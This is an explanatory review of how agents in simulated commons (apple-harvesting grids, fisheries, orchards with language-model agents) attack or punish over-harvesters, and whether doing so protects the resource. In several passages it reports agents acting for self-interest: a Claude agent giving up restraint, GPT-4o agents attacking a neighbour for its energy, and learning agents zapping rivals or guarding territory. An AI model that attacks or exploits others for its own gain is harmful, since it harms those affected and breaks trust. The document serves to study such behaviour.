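# Punishing over-harvesters in artificial commons: when agents attack those who deplete a shared resource, and whether it helps

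## Shared resources, over-harvesting and what an attack does

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and each user's harvest leaves less for everyone else. Common examples are fisheries, groundwater, pastures and irrigation canals. Researchers also build artificial commons, which are simulated worlds where software agents harvest something that grows back only if enough of it remains. Some of these agents learn by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). Others are language models that read a description of their surroundings and reply with an action. In many of these worlds, agents can attack each other. An attack is any act that harms or disables another agent, whatever the motive.

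Attacking over-harvesters does not necessarily help the resource. An agent that took too much may take less after being hit. It may also return to harvesting as much as before, in which case the attack reduces harvesting only while the agent is out of play. Or the attack may not help the resource at all and only give the attacker a larger share of what remains.

### Why users take too much

The stock of a resource is what remains unharvested at a given moment. The flow is the new growth, and its size depends on the stock. A simulated fishery in Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, has about the simplest rule that connects the two. Five language-model agents fish a lake that can hold C fish, and after each round the remaining fish double, up to that limit:

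next stock = the smaller of C and 2 × (stock − total catch)

Over-harvesting means taking so much that the stock shrinks or can no longer regrow. In a full lake with C = 100, a total catch of 50 leaves 50 fish, which double back to 100, so the agents can catch 50 every round indefinitely. If they try to catch 60 every round, the first catch leaves 40 fish, which become 80, and the second leaves 20, which become 40. In the third round the agents take all 40, and the lake is empty.

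Other simulations use the logistic curve that is standard in fisheries economics, including the one in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The stock then grows slowly when it is small or near capacity, and fastest at half of capacity. The doubling lake also gives its largest sustainable catch when the agents leave it half full.

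An agent can gain by taking an extra fish even when the lake is below the safe level. Each fish taken then means two fewer fish next round, but if five agents share that loss equally, the one who takes the fish gains one and loses two fifths. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form of this argument, which is that users keep taking as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than what they gain from one more unit. An agent that holds back gets nothing for it and still bears its share of the damage the others do. In game theory, taking more is usually the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the others do. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and it leaves everyone worse off than shared restraint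 would. This is called the "tragedy of the commons", after the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay, although the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented many real communities that avoid it.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little one agent's restraint achieves. The experiment put teams of five language-model agents into a simulated orchard. A team made up entirely of Claude Opus 5.5 agents waited for apples to regrow and kept the orchard alive much longer than any other team, though it too ran out of apples before the end. When one such agent was placed with four agents running other models, the orchard died as fast as it did under teams of those other models. The Claude agent soon stopped waiting, explaining in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others". This behaviour is what the theory predicts, but the experiment covered only three sampled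 orchards, so the exact timings are not very reliable.

An agent that over-harvests or free-rides while others hold back is a defector.

### The apple-harvesting game

Much of the research on attacks in artificial commons is based on a game that Perolat and colleagues built in 2017. Agents move around a two-dimensional grid and earn a reward for every apple they collect. Several of the experiments use twelve agents. At each step, an agent can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. It sees a window of the map 20 squares deep and 21 wide. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the map resets.

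The regrowth rule makes this a commons. An empty site's chance of growing a new apple in any step depends on how many apples hang within two squares of it. Later versions changed the numbers. In the best known, Commons Harvest, apples return much more slowly. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues, 2021) describes the collection of multi-agent test worlds that includes it.

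| Apples within radius 2 | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 game | Chance of regrowth per step, Commons Harvest (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.025 |

An isolated patch with one apple left has at most 12 empty sites in range, because only 12 squares lie within a distance of two from any square. Under the 2017 rules, each of those sites has a 0.01 chance of regrowing an apple at each step. Twelve sites together therefore yield an average of 0.12 new apples a step, or one in about eight steps. Recovery starts slowly because a site's chance stays at 0.01 with two apples nearby and rises to 0.05 only with three. If an agent eats the last apple before another grows, all 12 chances drop to zero and the patch stays empty for the rest of the episode, however many apples remain elsewhere on the map.

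An agent alone should leave a patch's last apple uneaten unless the episode is nearly over, because giving up that apple now keeps the patch alive. But if a rival will reach the apple within the next few steps, waiting earns nothing and the patch dies anyway, so any member of a group has a reason to eat it first, as Leibo and colleagues point out. Their slower regrowth rates make patience even harder, because the last apple yields only 0.012 new apples a step, or about one every 83 steps.

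### What an attack can consist of

Agents in the 2017 game attack each other with a time-out beam, which the literature also calls tagging or zapping. The beam is five squares wide and 10 or 20 squares long, depending on the experiment, and it removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the target loses the apples it would have collected in those 25 steps, and the attacker loses the time it spends chasing and aiming. In earlier experiments, human players could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues chose the beam instead because they thought it more realistic for an attack to affect what happens in the game than to change only the score.

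Papers describe the beam in similar terms, but its effects differ. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), the beam removes the target for 50 steps before it reappears at a random place, and an attacker has to wait four steps between shots. In the orchard of Guo and colleagues, the beam sends the target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps, so the target also loses the time it takes to walk back.

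Other attacks take away points or health, or kill the target, instead of imposing a time-out. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant called HarvestPatch, in which a hit takes 50 points from the target and one from the attacker. An apple is worth one point, and the target stays on the map and can go on eating. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation with language-model agents, a successful fight lowers the target's health points, and an agent whose health reaches zero dies. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), agents can kill one another outright and take the victim's energy. Rehm's fishery has no weapon, but the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and a majority can expel a member.

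The form of the attack limits how it can help the stock. A fine leaves the target free to harvest, so the stock benefits only if some agent changes its behavior. Death and permanent expulsion end the target's harvesting, so they cannot improve its conduct, although they may deter the remaining agents. A time-out is the hardest of these attacks to interpret because the stock could benefit from the target's absence, from a change in the target's behavior afterward, or from a change in other agents' behavior.

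### Deterrence, removal and exclusion

Punishment deters over-harvesting when the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Evidence of deterrence would be a target that harvests less after it returns, or that leaves a last apple it would once have eaten. If eating a last apple earns one point and the fine for being hit is 50, eating it brings an expected loss once the chance of a hit exceeds one in 50. A time-out is a weaker deterrent. The target loses whatever it would have picked in 25 steps, which is a lot in a full orchard and close to nothing in a bare one, so the threat is weakest when the stock is lowest.

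A target that harvests less after being hit has not necessarily been deterred. In *Punishment*, which reviews experiments on people, Raihani and Bshary (2019) warn that players who cooperate more after a punishment may only be responding to the cooperation of those around them. In several studies that accounted for this, the extra effect of the punishment disappeared. The equivalent check in the apple game is to compare an agent returning from a time-out with agents that nobody hit, at the same density of apples. The 2017 agents could not remember being hit, because they chose each action from their current view of the map. Attacks could deter them only slowly, as training changed their policies over many episodes.

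The removal effect is the relief to the stock when an agent that has been hit cannot harvest, whether or not its behaviour changes. With this effect alone, the stock recovers while the target is away and starts to fall again once it returns, and the target eats as fast as before during the steps it is in play. At 0.12 new apples a step, a 25-step time-out gives a patch with one apple left enough time to grow about three more, if nobody else harvests there. Rehm's harshest setting shows the same effect across a whole population. The lake's capacity falls to 56, which allows a sustainable catch of 28 fish a round, but five agents need seven each, or 35 in total. Expelling any one of them lowers the total need to exactly 28, whether or not that agent ever broke a rule.

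Designers sometimes want removal for its own sake. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for governing knowledge bases that AI agents share, treats sanctions on agents without memory as containment, because limiting how often such an agent can act restricts the damage even if the agent learns nothing. Experimenters can also separate removal from deterrence by adding a planted bot, an agent with a fixed policy of over-harvesting. Attacks cannot deter this bot, so if attacking it helps the stock, the benefit must come from its absence or from what the other agents do.

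Exclusion means keeping others out of part of the resource to harvest it alone. An agent that succeeds is in nearly the position of a lone harvester, and it can leave the last apple unpicked because the regrowth will be its own. Such an agent stays in a small area and attacks any other agent that enters, greedy or not, and apples are plentiful inside the area and sparse outside it. The 2017 experiments produced an agent of this kind. Usage of the term varies. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in this game to "the exclusion of competing agents", but it is describing time-outs that reduce the number of active harvesters, which is the removal effect.

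A single hit can do several of these things at once, or none of them. Raihani and Bshary describe a competitive function of punishment, in which harming somebody benefits the attacker by improving its position relative to the target, without changing what the target does. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, draw a similar distinction between punishment that makes free riders cooperate and punishment that only lowers their payoff. In a commons, a rise in the attacker's harvest without a rise in the group's total indicates that the attack only enriched the attacker.

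### When an attack is a punishment

Punishment, or a sanction, is harm that an agent imposes on another in response to what the other did, usually at some loss to itself. Biologists often use a stricter definition. Raihani and Bshary start from Clutton-Brock and Parker's, which has three parts: one individual cheats, the harmed party accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then cooperates more with the punisher, who ends up better off. Firing a time-out beam meets the second part almost automatically, since aiming takes time, but the other two need evidence.

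It is hard to show that agents attack others for over-harvesting, because the agent that eats the last apple in a patch is also the nearest competitor for whatever grows there next. An agent that attacks only to increase its own harvest would pick the same target as one that attacks to punish over-harvesting. Researchers therefore have to compare agents that are equally close to the attacker and equally in its way, and see whether the one that has just stripped a patch is attacked more often. McKee and colleagues call the weapon a "punishment beam", which describes a possible use but doesn't establish that agents use it that way.

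Some attacks are plainly not punishment for over-harvesting. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Under the default instructions, agents running on GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, though the number of trials was probably very small, since all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of a sixth. There was nothing to harvest, so the victims were attacked for their energy and not for over-harvesting. If a simulation like this had included apples to harvest, a count of attacks alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence of enforcement. An attack should therefore be called punishment only after someone has shown that the target's conduct was the reason for it.

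One well-known problem with genuine punishment is second-order free riding, in which agents don't over-harvest but leave others to bear the burden of punishing those who do. These agents benefit from the protected resource without that burden, so they do better than the punishers. As Krasnow and colleagues explain, they can then displace the punishers until the original free riders return.

Antisocial punishment is the punishment of people who cooperate. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) use the term in *Justine Effect* for punishing the players who contribute most to their group. According to *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015), free riders in some cultures punish cooperators, which reduces cooperation.

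## What theory predicts about punishing over-harvesters

Whether the threat of an attack restrains an over-harvester depends on the gain from over-harvesting (g), the loss from a hit (L) and the chance that over-harvesting leads to a hit (p). An agent that cares only about its own harvest will hold back if

pL > g

### When the threat of a hit deters

Suppose an agent picks 0.2 apples a step on average and gains 1 apple by eating the last one in a patch. With a 25-step time-out, the length in the original apple game, the agent loses 5 apples, so the threat deters it if p, the chance of being hit, is above 0.2. With a 5-step time-out, which some tests with planted bots use, it loses only 1 apple, so even a certain hit would just cancel the gain and couldn't deter it. The 50-point fine in HarvestPatch deters it if p is above just 0.02.

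These results depend on the assumed numbers. An agent gains at most one apple by eating a patch's last apple, because it also gives up its share of whatever the patch would have grown. If that share is worth half an apple, g falls to 0.5, and a 5-step time-out deters when p is above 0.5. The harvest rate matters even more. If a depleted orchard yields the agent only 0.04 apples a step, a 25-step time-out makes it miss only 1 apple and no longer deters. With p at 0.2, the time-out would have to last more than 125 steps to deter.

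The condition also assumes that agents who hold back are never attacked. If they are attacked with chance q, the condition becomes (p − q)L > g. When p and q are equal, attacks don't deter over-harvesting, however harsh they are. Suppose attackers hit 40% of over-harvesters and 25% of restrained agents. With a 25-step time-out, that difference of 0.15 raises an over-harvester's expected loss by only 0.75 apples, which is less than the one apple it gains, so attacks would be frequent but wouldn't deter over-harvesting.

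### How much relief a time-out brings

Time-outs can still protect the stock by keeping harvesters out of play. Suppose each of 12 agents plays for 50 steps before a beam removes it for 25. Each agent is then in play for 50 of every 75 steps, so on average 8 of the 12 are active. Attackers land 12 hits every 75 steps, or 160 per 1,000. With 5-step time-outs, each agent is in play for 50 of every 55 steps, so about 10.9 are active on average, even though attackers land more hits, 218 per 1,000 steps.

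Whether this saves the orchard depends on how fast it regrows. If each active agent eats 0.2 apples a step, twelve eat 2.4 and eight eat 1.6, so an orchard that can replace 2 apples a step would shrink under twelve agents and survive under eight. With 5-step time-outs, the agents still eat about 2.2 apples a step, more than the orchard can replace. To cut the average number of active agents to ten, which the orchard could sustain, attackers would have to hit each agent after every 25 steps of play, or 400 hits in total per 1,000 steps.

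Attackers also harvest less while they chase and aim. If an attack takes 5 steps and a hit puts the target in a 25-step time-out, the two agents lose 30 steps of harvesting between them, 25 of them the target's. With a 5-step time-out, they lose 5 steps each.

This reasoning probably overstates how much attacks relieve the stock, because it assumes a fixed harvest rate. When some agents are out, the others find more apples and may eat faster. The relief also depends on which agents the attackers hit, since knocking out one that was already harvesting little does little for the stock.

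### What the attacker gains

An agent that spends 5 steps attacking gives up 1 apple at the assumed harvest rate. If the attack saves a patch that will yield V more apples, and twelve agents share them equally, the attacker gets V/12, so it gains overall only if V is above 12. The group gains if V is above 1. When V is between 1 and 12, the attack would help the group, but a self-interested agent has no reason to make it.

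Under the 2017 regrowth rules, a patch that harvesters keep at one apple takes about 100 steps to yield 12 apples. In Commons Harvest it takes about 1,000 steps, as long as a whole episode of the 2017 game. An agent that defended a nearly bare patch in Commons Harvest would hardly ever regain what it gave up to do so, unless the patch had time to fill up and grow faster.

But a time-out can also free apples for the attacker. A target that is out for 25 steps leaves about 5 apples uneaten. Attacking loses the attacker about one apple, so it comes out ahead if it picks more than one fifth of these, even if it saves no patch. If the eleven remaining agents share them equally, the attacker gets only 0.45 apples and loses overall. Self-interested attacks should therefore be most common where two agents compete for the same few trees. A 5-step time-out frees only 1 apple, so the attacker breaks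 even at best, and a fine frees none.

Sethi and Somanathan (1996) point out in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* that rational, self-interested agents in a game with a known end never sacrifice reward to punish others, because the punishment comes after the damage is done and gains them nothing. This applies more to fines than to time-outs, which may immediately free up apples for the attacker.

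### Who pays for punishment

Second-order free riders still get their V/12 when someone else saves a patch, and they keep the apple that the attack would have cost.

Punishing is harder to sustain in larger groups, because the punisher's share of the benefit shrinks while it loses just as much by punishing. Yet people punish non-cooperators even in one-off encounters. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues called this an evolutionary puzzle in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), since existing models suggested that altruistic cooperation among non-relatives was stable only in small groups. Private gain doesn't fully solve the puzzle, because punishment that benefits the punisher may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). In the orchard, one guard may be enough to save a patch, and a second guard would then lose by attacking without protecting the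 patch any further.

One proposed answer is to attack second-order free riders, the agents who fail to attack over-harvesters, as well as the over-harvesters themselves. An agent then no longer gains by leaving the punishing to others. But *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that this can support harmful rules just as well as useful ones. The condition pL > g applies to any act, harmful or not. If agents attacked everyone who left a ripe apple hanging, stripping patches would be the safe choice, and no single agent would gain by stopping. So a stable pattern of punishment is not in itself evidence that the punishment protects the resource.

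Punishers can also share the loss. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters collectively. In the orchard, if an agent gives up 1 apple to attack and saves a patch worth 3, it gets back only a quarter of an apple. Five agents splitting the loss would give up 0.2 apples each and come out slightly ahead. Each would still do better if the other four attacked without it, so sharing the loss reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The loss from using a time-out beam is also hard to share, because one agent has to stop harvesting to fire it.

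#### Paying into a fund beforehand

In pool punishment, agents pay into a fund before they know who will free-ride, and the fund pays for the sanctions. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared this with peer punishment, in which individuals punish offenders themselves, at their own cost. It found that peer punishment is more efficient but pool punishment is more stable.

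Peer punishment uses fewer apples than a punishment fund when nobody over-harvests, because punishers give up apples only after an offence. Suppose twelve agents each put half an apple into a fund every round. Together they give up 6 apples a round even if nobody over-harvests, while peer punishers who give up 1 apple per offence would lose none. But this also makes peer punishment fragile. When nobody over-harvests, agents willing to punish behave the same way and collect the same number of apples as agents that would never punish. The unwilling agents can therefore become common by chance, and this shows only when an over-harvester appears and too few agents respond. With a fund, an agent that doesn't contribute is easy to identify even when nobody over-harvests.

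According to Sigmund and colleagues, agents that imitate successful behaviour come to use pool punishment if the sanctions also fall on those who don't contribute to the punishment fund, and peer punishment otherwise. Both emerge only if agents can stay out of the joint activity. Without that option, a few punishers among many free riders would lose an enormous amount by punishing them. Once free riding has ruined the joint activity, agents do better by leaving it, and a small group of cooperators can then start again.

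Most artificial commons don't meet this condition. An agent in the apple game has no other source of reward, so it can't leave the orchard and wait until the others harvest less. If the result carries over, punishment should have trouble getting started among agents who all over-harvest, though it might survive if most agents already held back. However, the model deals with contributions to a joint project and doesn't include a shared stock that shrinks.

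#### Punishers from outside the group

In *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Song and colleagues assigned punishment to a separate population of overseers. The other agents play a public goods game in which each player can contribute c to a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among the G players. Each player has one overseer, who decides in advance whether to punish the player for contributing nothing. Punishing reduces the overseer's payoff by α and the player's by β. In each population, strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, a rule known as replicator dynamics.

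Cooperation spreads when

β × (share of overseers who punish) > c − rc/G

This is the deterrence condition again, where L is the fine, p is the share of overseers who punish, and the right-hand side is what a player saves by not contributing. With c = 1, r = 3 and G = 5, that saving is 0.4, so a fine of 1 deters free-riding if more than 40% of overseers punish.

The overseers also need a reason to punish. Their payoff in this model depends on how cooperative the players are and on whether they choose to punish. If choosing to punish brings a higher payoff when players cooperate and an advantage larger than α when players defect, all overseers always end up punishing and all players end up cooperating. Without any such advantage, punishing lowers an overseer's payoff, so the share of punishers falls as long as anyone defects.

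The equations also predict that if punishing has a net benefit when most players cooperate but not when most defect, the outcome depends on where the population starts. If punishing has a net benefit only when defection is common, the system cycles, because punishment restores cooperation, which removes the benefit of punishing. Wang and colleagues show that punishers can survive when they receive compensation, but they assume this compensation and don't explain where it would come from. In a real commons it might be a wage or a right to part of the harvest.

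### When the stock responds

The models of punishment funds and overseers have no resource that can run out, but Sethi and Somanathan's model has one. In it, a fixed number of users choose how much effort to put into harvesting and share the catch in proportion to their effort. The catch per unit of effort falls as total effort rises. Some users limit their effort, and users may punish those who don't. Punishing is voluntary and reduces the punisher's own payoff, and nobody punishes a user for failing to punish. More successful behaviour spreads over time, while the stock grows or shrinks depending on the total harvest.

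Restraint can last in this model even though every punisher would do better if it stopped punishing. Once nearly everyone limits their harvest, punishers have hardly anyone to punish, so their disadvantage almost disappears. The disadvantage of restraint doesn't shrink in the same way, because a restrained user always gives up part of its possible catch.

Sethi and Somanathan show that whenever unrestrained harvesting is stable and leaves some stock, there is also a cooperative equilibrium with a larger stock. This equilibrium is stable if the damage from sanctions is large enough relative to g, the gain from defecting. That gain rises with the price of the resource and with better harvesting technology, and falls when users could earn more from other work. If the price doubles and sanctions stay the same, g doubles, and a penalty worth 5 must follow 40% of offences instead of 20%. A community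 can therefore lose a working system of punishment without anyone changing the rules. Outsiders whom local users cannot punish can have the same effect.

The breakdown can also be permanent. Once many users over-harvest, each punisher has more offenders to deal with and each offender faces fewer punishers. Restraint may not return even if the price goes back to its old level, and the stock may fall to zero in the meantime. This fits the observation that commons tend to stay cooperative or uncooperative for long periods. Standard repeated-game theory explains that observation less well. It shows that self-interested users can sustain restraint if they care enough about the future, but it also allows almost any other pattern, including endless alternation between restraint and over-harvesting.

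It is hard to say how close any particular commons is to such a threshold. The SES Library, an online collection of models of people and natural resources, notes that Sethi and Somanathan don't give the explicit parameter values needed to replicate their results. The model shows the direction of each effect but doesn't give a general figure for how large a penalty must be.

#### Cheaters who avoid detection

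Over-harvesters may also try to lower p. Ibrahim's *Conditional Defection in the Commons (Pay to escape)* updates a model from a 2022 article in which they do this. Agents live on a grid where each square's resource regrows along a logistic curve. Greedy agents harvest a lot and sustainable agents harvest a little. Some sustainable agents are punishers, who look for greedy agents within two squares and, depending on the setting, kill them, fine them or suspend their next harvest.

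An agent in this model cannot change its harvesting during its lifetime, and its offspring behave the same way unless a mutation occurs. Punishment therefore never deters an individual. It can only remove greedy agents or leave them with less energy to reproduce. The model divides each fine among the agents around the offender, so the punisher can receive a share. Punishers detect an agent's type, not its latest harvest, so a greedy agent that has just sat out a round can be suspended again immediately.

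When a punisher is nearby, a greedy agent can spend some of its payoff to escape detection. The model adds up this spending across the whole map and reduces every punisher's accuracy accordingly. If punishers normally detect 80% of the greedy agents in range and the spending cuts accuracy by half, they detect 40%. If the spending is large enough, they detect none but still lose payoff by looking. Spending rises when more greedy agents are near punishers, so detection gets worse as over-harvesting spreads. Ibrahim concludes that evasion can let greed persist or take over even where punishment would otherwise contain it.

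The conclusion depends on the assumption that all evasion goes into one total. Evasion by one cheater therefore makes it harder to catch an unrelated cheater on the other side of the map. This would be strange if agents were hiding behind trees, but more plausible if they were jamming a shared monitoring system. The model also lets the resource recover from depletion, because an empty square starts again with a small amount of resource. The apple game has no such restart, so a period of poor detection there would do lasting harm.

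### Who may punish, and how much

Letting everyone punish can be worse than letting nobody punish. In one simulation, 50 agents collect energy and can give some to poorer neighbours. Agents burn energy faster the more they hold, so sharing reduces waste. Unrestricted punishment lets any agent spend 1 unit of energy to take 5 from a richer neighbour. Legitimate punishment allows this only if the punisher has a better record of sharing than its target. Every 50 rounds, the least successful agent copies the most successful one, with small random changes.

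| Average energy per agent | Scarce energy | Plentiful energy |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 138 | 270 |
| Unrestricted punishment | 131 | 216 |
| Legitimate punishment | 149 | 258 |

Each average comes from 100 runs. When energy was scarce, legitimate punishment raised the average by about 8%. When it was plentiful, agents did better without punishment, because they already shared to build a reputation and punishment brought only losses. Unrestricted punishment came last in both cases, and when energy was scarce, more than half of it hit agents who shared. But in an earlier version, where agents forgot good deeds suddenly instead of gradually, unrestricted punishment beat no punishment when energy was scarce.

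In this simulation, new energy arrives at a fixed rate whatever the agents do, so they cannot over-harvest a stock. The simulation still suggests that restricting who may punish could matter as much as the size of the penalty. A time-out beam has no such restriction, so greedy agents can fire it at restrained ones.

The size of the penalty is the subject of Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*. They wanted to know when graduated sanctions would emerge, meaning small penalties for small offences and much larger ones for serious offences. Elinor Ostrom found these in many long-lasting commons. In the simulation, four agents repeatedly choose a harvest from 0 to 5. If h is an agent's own harvest and m is the group's average, it receives

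h − 0.8m − 0.05m²

If all four harvest 2, each receives 0.2, the best they can do together. But each gains by taking more. An agent that takes 3 while the others take 2 receives about 0.95, a gain of 0.75. If all four take 5, each loses 0.25. For rational agents who occasionally make mistakes, the best fine equals the 0.75 gain from taking 3. An inspector sees every harvest, so p is 1 and L only has to match g.

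Zosh and colleagues then replaced the rational agents with ones that learned from experience. These agents tried different harvests, remembered the average payoff of each and experimented less over time. A simulated planner searched for the fines that gave the agents the highest total payoff. In some runs, the agents also applied what they learned to similar harvests, so a bad result from harvesting 3 made 2 and 4 look worse.

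| Harvest | Fine from theory | Planner, no similarity | Planner, with similarity | Planner, fines returned to the group | Chosen by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 2.42 | 10 | 9.99 | 5.53 |

Among learning agents that used similarity, the fines from theory recovered only about 15% of the welfare that selfish harvesting destroys. A fine that only cancels the gain from a larger harvest gives a learner little reason to stop trying it, and every trial hurts the group. The planner's fines for the same agents recovered about 91%. They were close to graduated, with a small fine for harvesting 3 and the maximum of 10 for harvesting 5, although the fine rose slightly less from 3 to 4 than from 2 to 3. For agents that did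 not use similarity, the planner's fines recovered about as much welfare but were not graduated.

A harsh fine for a small offence can backfire because agents generalise between similar harvests. An agent fined 10 for harvesting 3 also becomes wary of harvesting 2, the amount the planner wants. When the group got the fines back, severe punishment no longer wasted anything, so the planner set fines at or near the maximum for harvests of 4 and 5, but it still kept the fine for 3 low.

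Under voting, two parties proposed fines, agents voted for the proposal they expected to benefit them more, and the losing party revised its proposal. The winning fines recovered about 81% of the lost welfare, but they included a fine of 2.70 for harvesting 1, which penalized agents for taking less than the best level for the group. Zosh and colleagues explain that the winning party has no reason to improve its proposal as long as it keeps beating its rival, so a wasteful rule can survive.

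The fines change behaviour here without removing anyone, so this is the simplest form of deterrence, with perfect monitoring and the same payoffs every round. The agents also have no stock to deplete while they learn. In an orchard, the apples could easily run out during the thousands of rounds these agents need to settle on a harvest of 2.

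## Agents that learn to attack from their own rewards

In theory, a self-interested agent will attack when temporarily removing a rival leaves more apples for itself. In two games from 2017, agents had to discover this themselves, with no direct reward for hitting anyone. Apples grow back in Gathering whatever the agents do, but in the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, agents can harvest so many that none grow back.

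Agents in both games use deep Q-learning. Each agent has a neural network that estimates, from the current view of the map, how much reward will follow from each action. After every step, the agent compares its estimate with the reward it received plus its best estimate for the next view, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random so that it keeps trying other actions. With the usual discount in both games, a reward loses 1% of its value for every step of delay, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. Each agent learns separately and treats the others as part of its surroundings.

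### Fighting over apples that always grow back

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents in Gathering, a game where each apple reappears a fixed time after an agent eats it. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, they counted how often the agents fired while both were in play.

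The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when time-outs were long. Both results fit the explanation that agents learn to attack because it leaves them more apples. A rival takes a larger share of a small supply, and a long time-out gives the attacker more time to collect alone. When apples returned so fast that one agent couldn't collect them all, even patient agents didn't learn to attack.

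Patient agents attacked more than impatient ones, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues say this is because aiming at a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents trained on a larger store of past experience attacked less, since the extra experience helped them learn to dodge.

The researchers then matched peaceful agents, trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs, against aggressive ones, trained with scarce apples and long time-outs. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent earns more reward by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive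 one never gets.

Agents in Gathering cannot permanently deplete the resource, so attacks there have no over-harvesting to punish and cannot protect the resource. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which still uses the game, describes aggression in it as a waste of time that lowers the total harvest, so attacking is the uncooperative act.

### Twelve learners in an orchard that can die

Perolat and colleagues put twelve deep Q-learners on a large open map of the apple game. Each had the 25-step time-out beam and was rewarded only for apples.

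An agent trained alone on a smaller map learned to harvest efficiently without depleting its orchard. Discounting helps explain why this is harder in a group. A patch with one apple left grows at most 0.12 apples a step. If an agent always leaves one apple and eats each new one as it appears, that future harvest is worth about 12 apples to it now. Eating the last apple would give up those 12 for one. But if twelve agents share the patch equally, each agent's share is worth only about one apple, so it gains nothing by waiting.

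Perolat and colleagues used four measures because one agent's score gives little information about the group. The examples in this table assume twelve agents and an episode of 1,000 steps.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples that all agents collect, divided by the number of steps | 2.4 if each agent collects 200 apples |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 if all collect the same; about 0.08 if one agent collects everything |
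| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect their apples | 500 if they harvest steadily throughout; 250 if they harvest steadily until the orchard dies at step 500 |
| Peace | Average number of agents not in a time-out | 12 if nobody lands a hit; 8 if each agent spends a third of the episode in time-outs |

The sustainability score depends on when agents pick apples, not how many they pick. A nearly bare orchard that yields a few apples at a steady rate scores as well as a full one, so a rise in sustainability means more when efficiency also rises.

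### From plenty to collapse to fighting

Training on the open map went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

The naivety phase lasts for about 900 episodes. At first the agents move at random and eat any apples they come across. The orchard stays healthy throughout each episode, and efficiency is close to its peak. The agents then learn to head for areas with more apples. They find no benefit in using the beam and soon stop, so peace rises.

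Stray shots may also have helped preserve the orchard early on. An agent that picks at random among eight actions fires about 125 times in 1,000 steps. Some of these shots would have hit other agents and kept them from harvesting.

The tragedy phase begins around episode 900, when the agents have become good enough at finding apples to destroy the orchard. Sustainability, which was already falling, now drops sharply. At the low point, the agents collect less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random. In a video from this phase, the orchard is dead by about step 500, roughly halfway through the episode.

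Maturity begins around episode 1,500, when agents discover that hitting a rival when apples are very scarce leaves them apples the rival would have taken. With further training, they also start attacking when apples are less scarce, and then when there are plenty. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recover to slightly above their original levels. In a video of agents trained for 3,900 episodes, the orchard survives the whole episode.

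Perolat and colleagues attribute this recovery to the removal effect. Because some agents are always in time-out, the orchard has time to regrow even if the agents still in play show no restraint.

The researchers also trained agents on the same map without the beam. These agents often depleted the orchard before the episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. This is good evidence that the beam protected the orchard, but it doesn't show how, because removing the beam also removes time-outs, defended territories and any threat of being hit.

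### One armed agent, and maps with walls

Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents would learn to defend a territory by letting only one of the twelve use the beam. Across repeated runs, the armed agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others and used the beam to keep them out. It collected more apples than they did and generally kept a healthy stock in its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents depleted most of the rest of the map.

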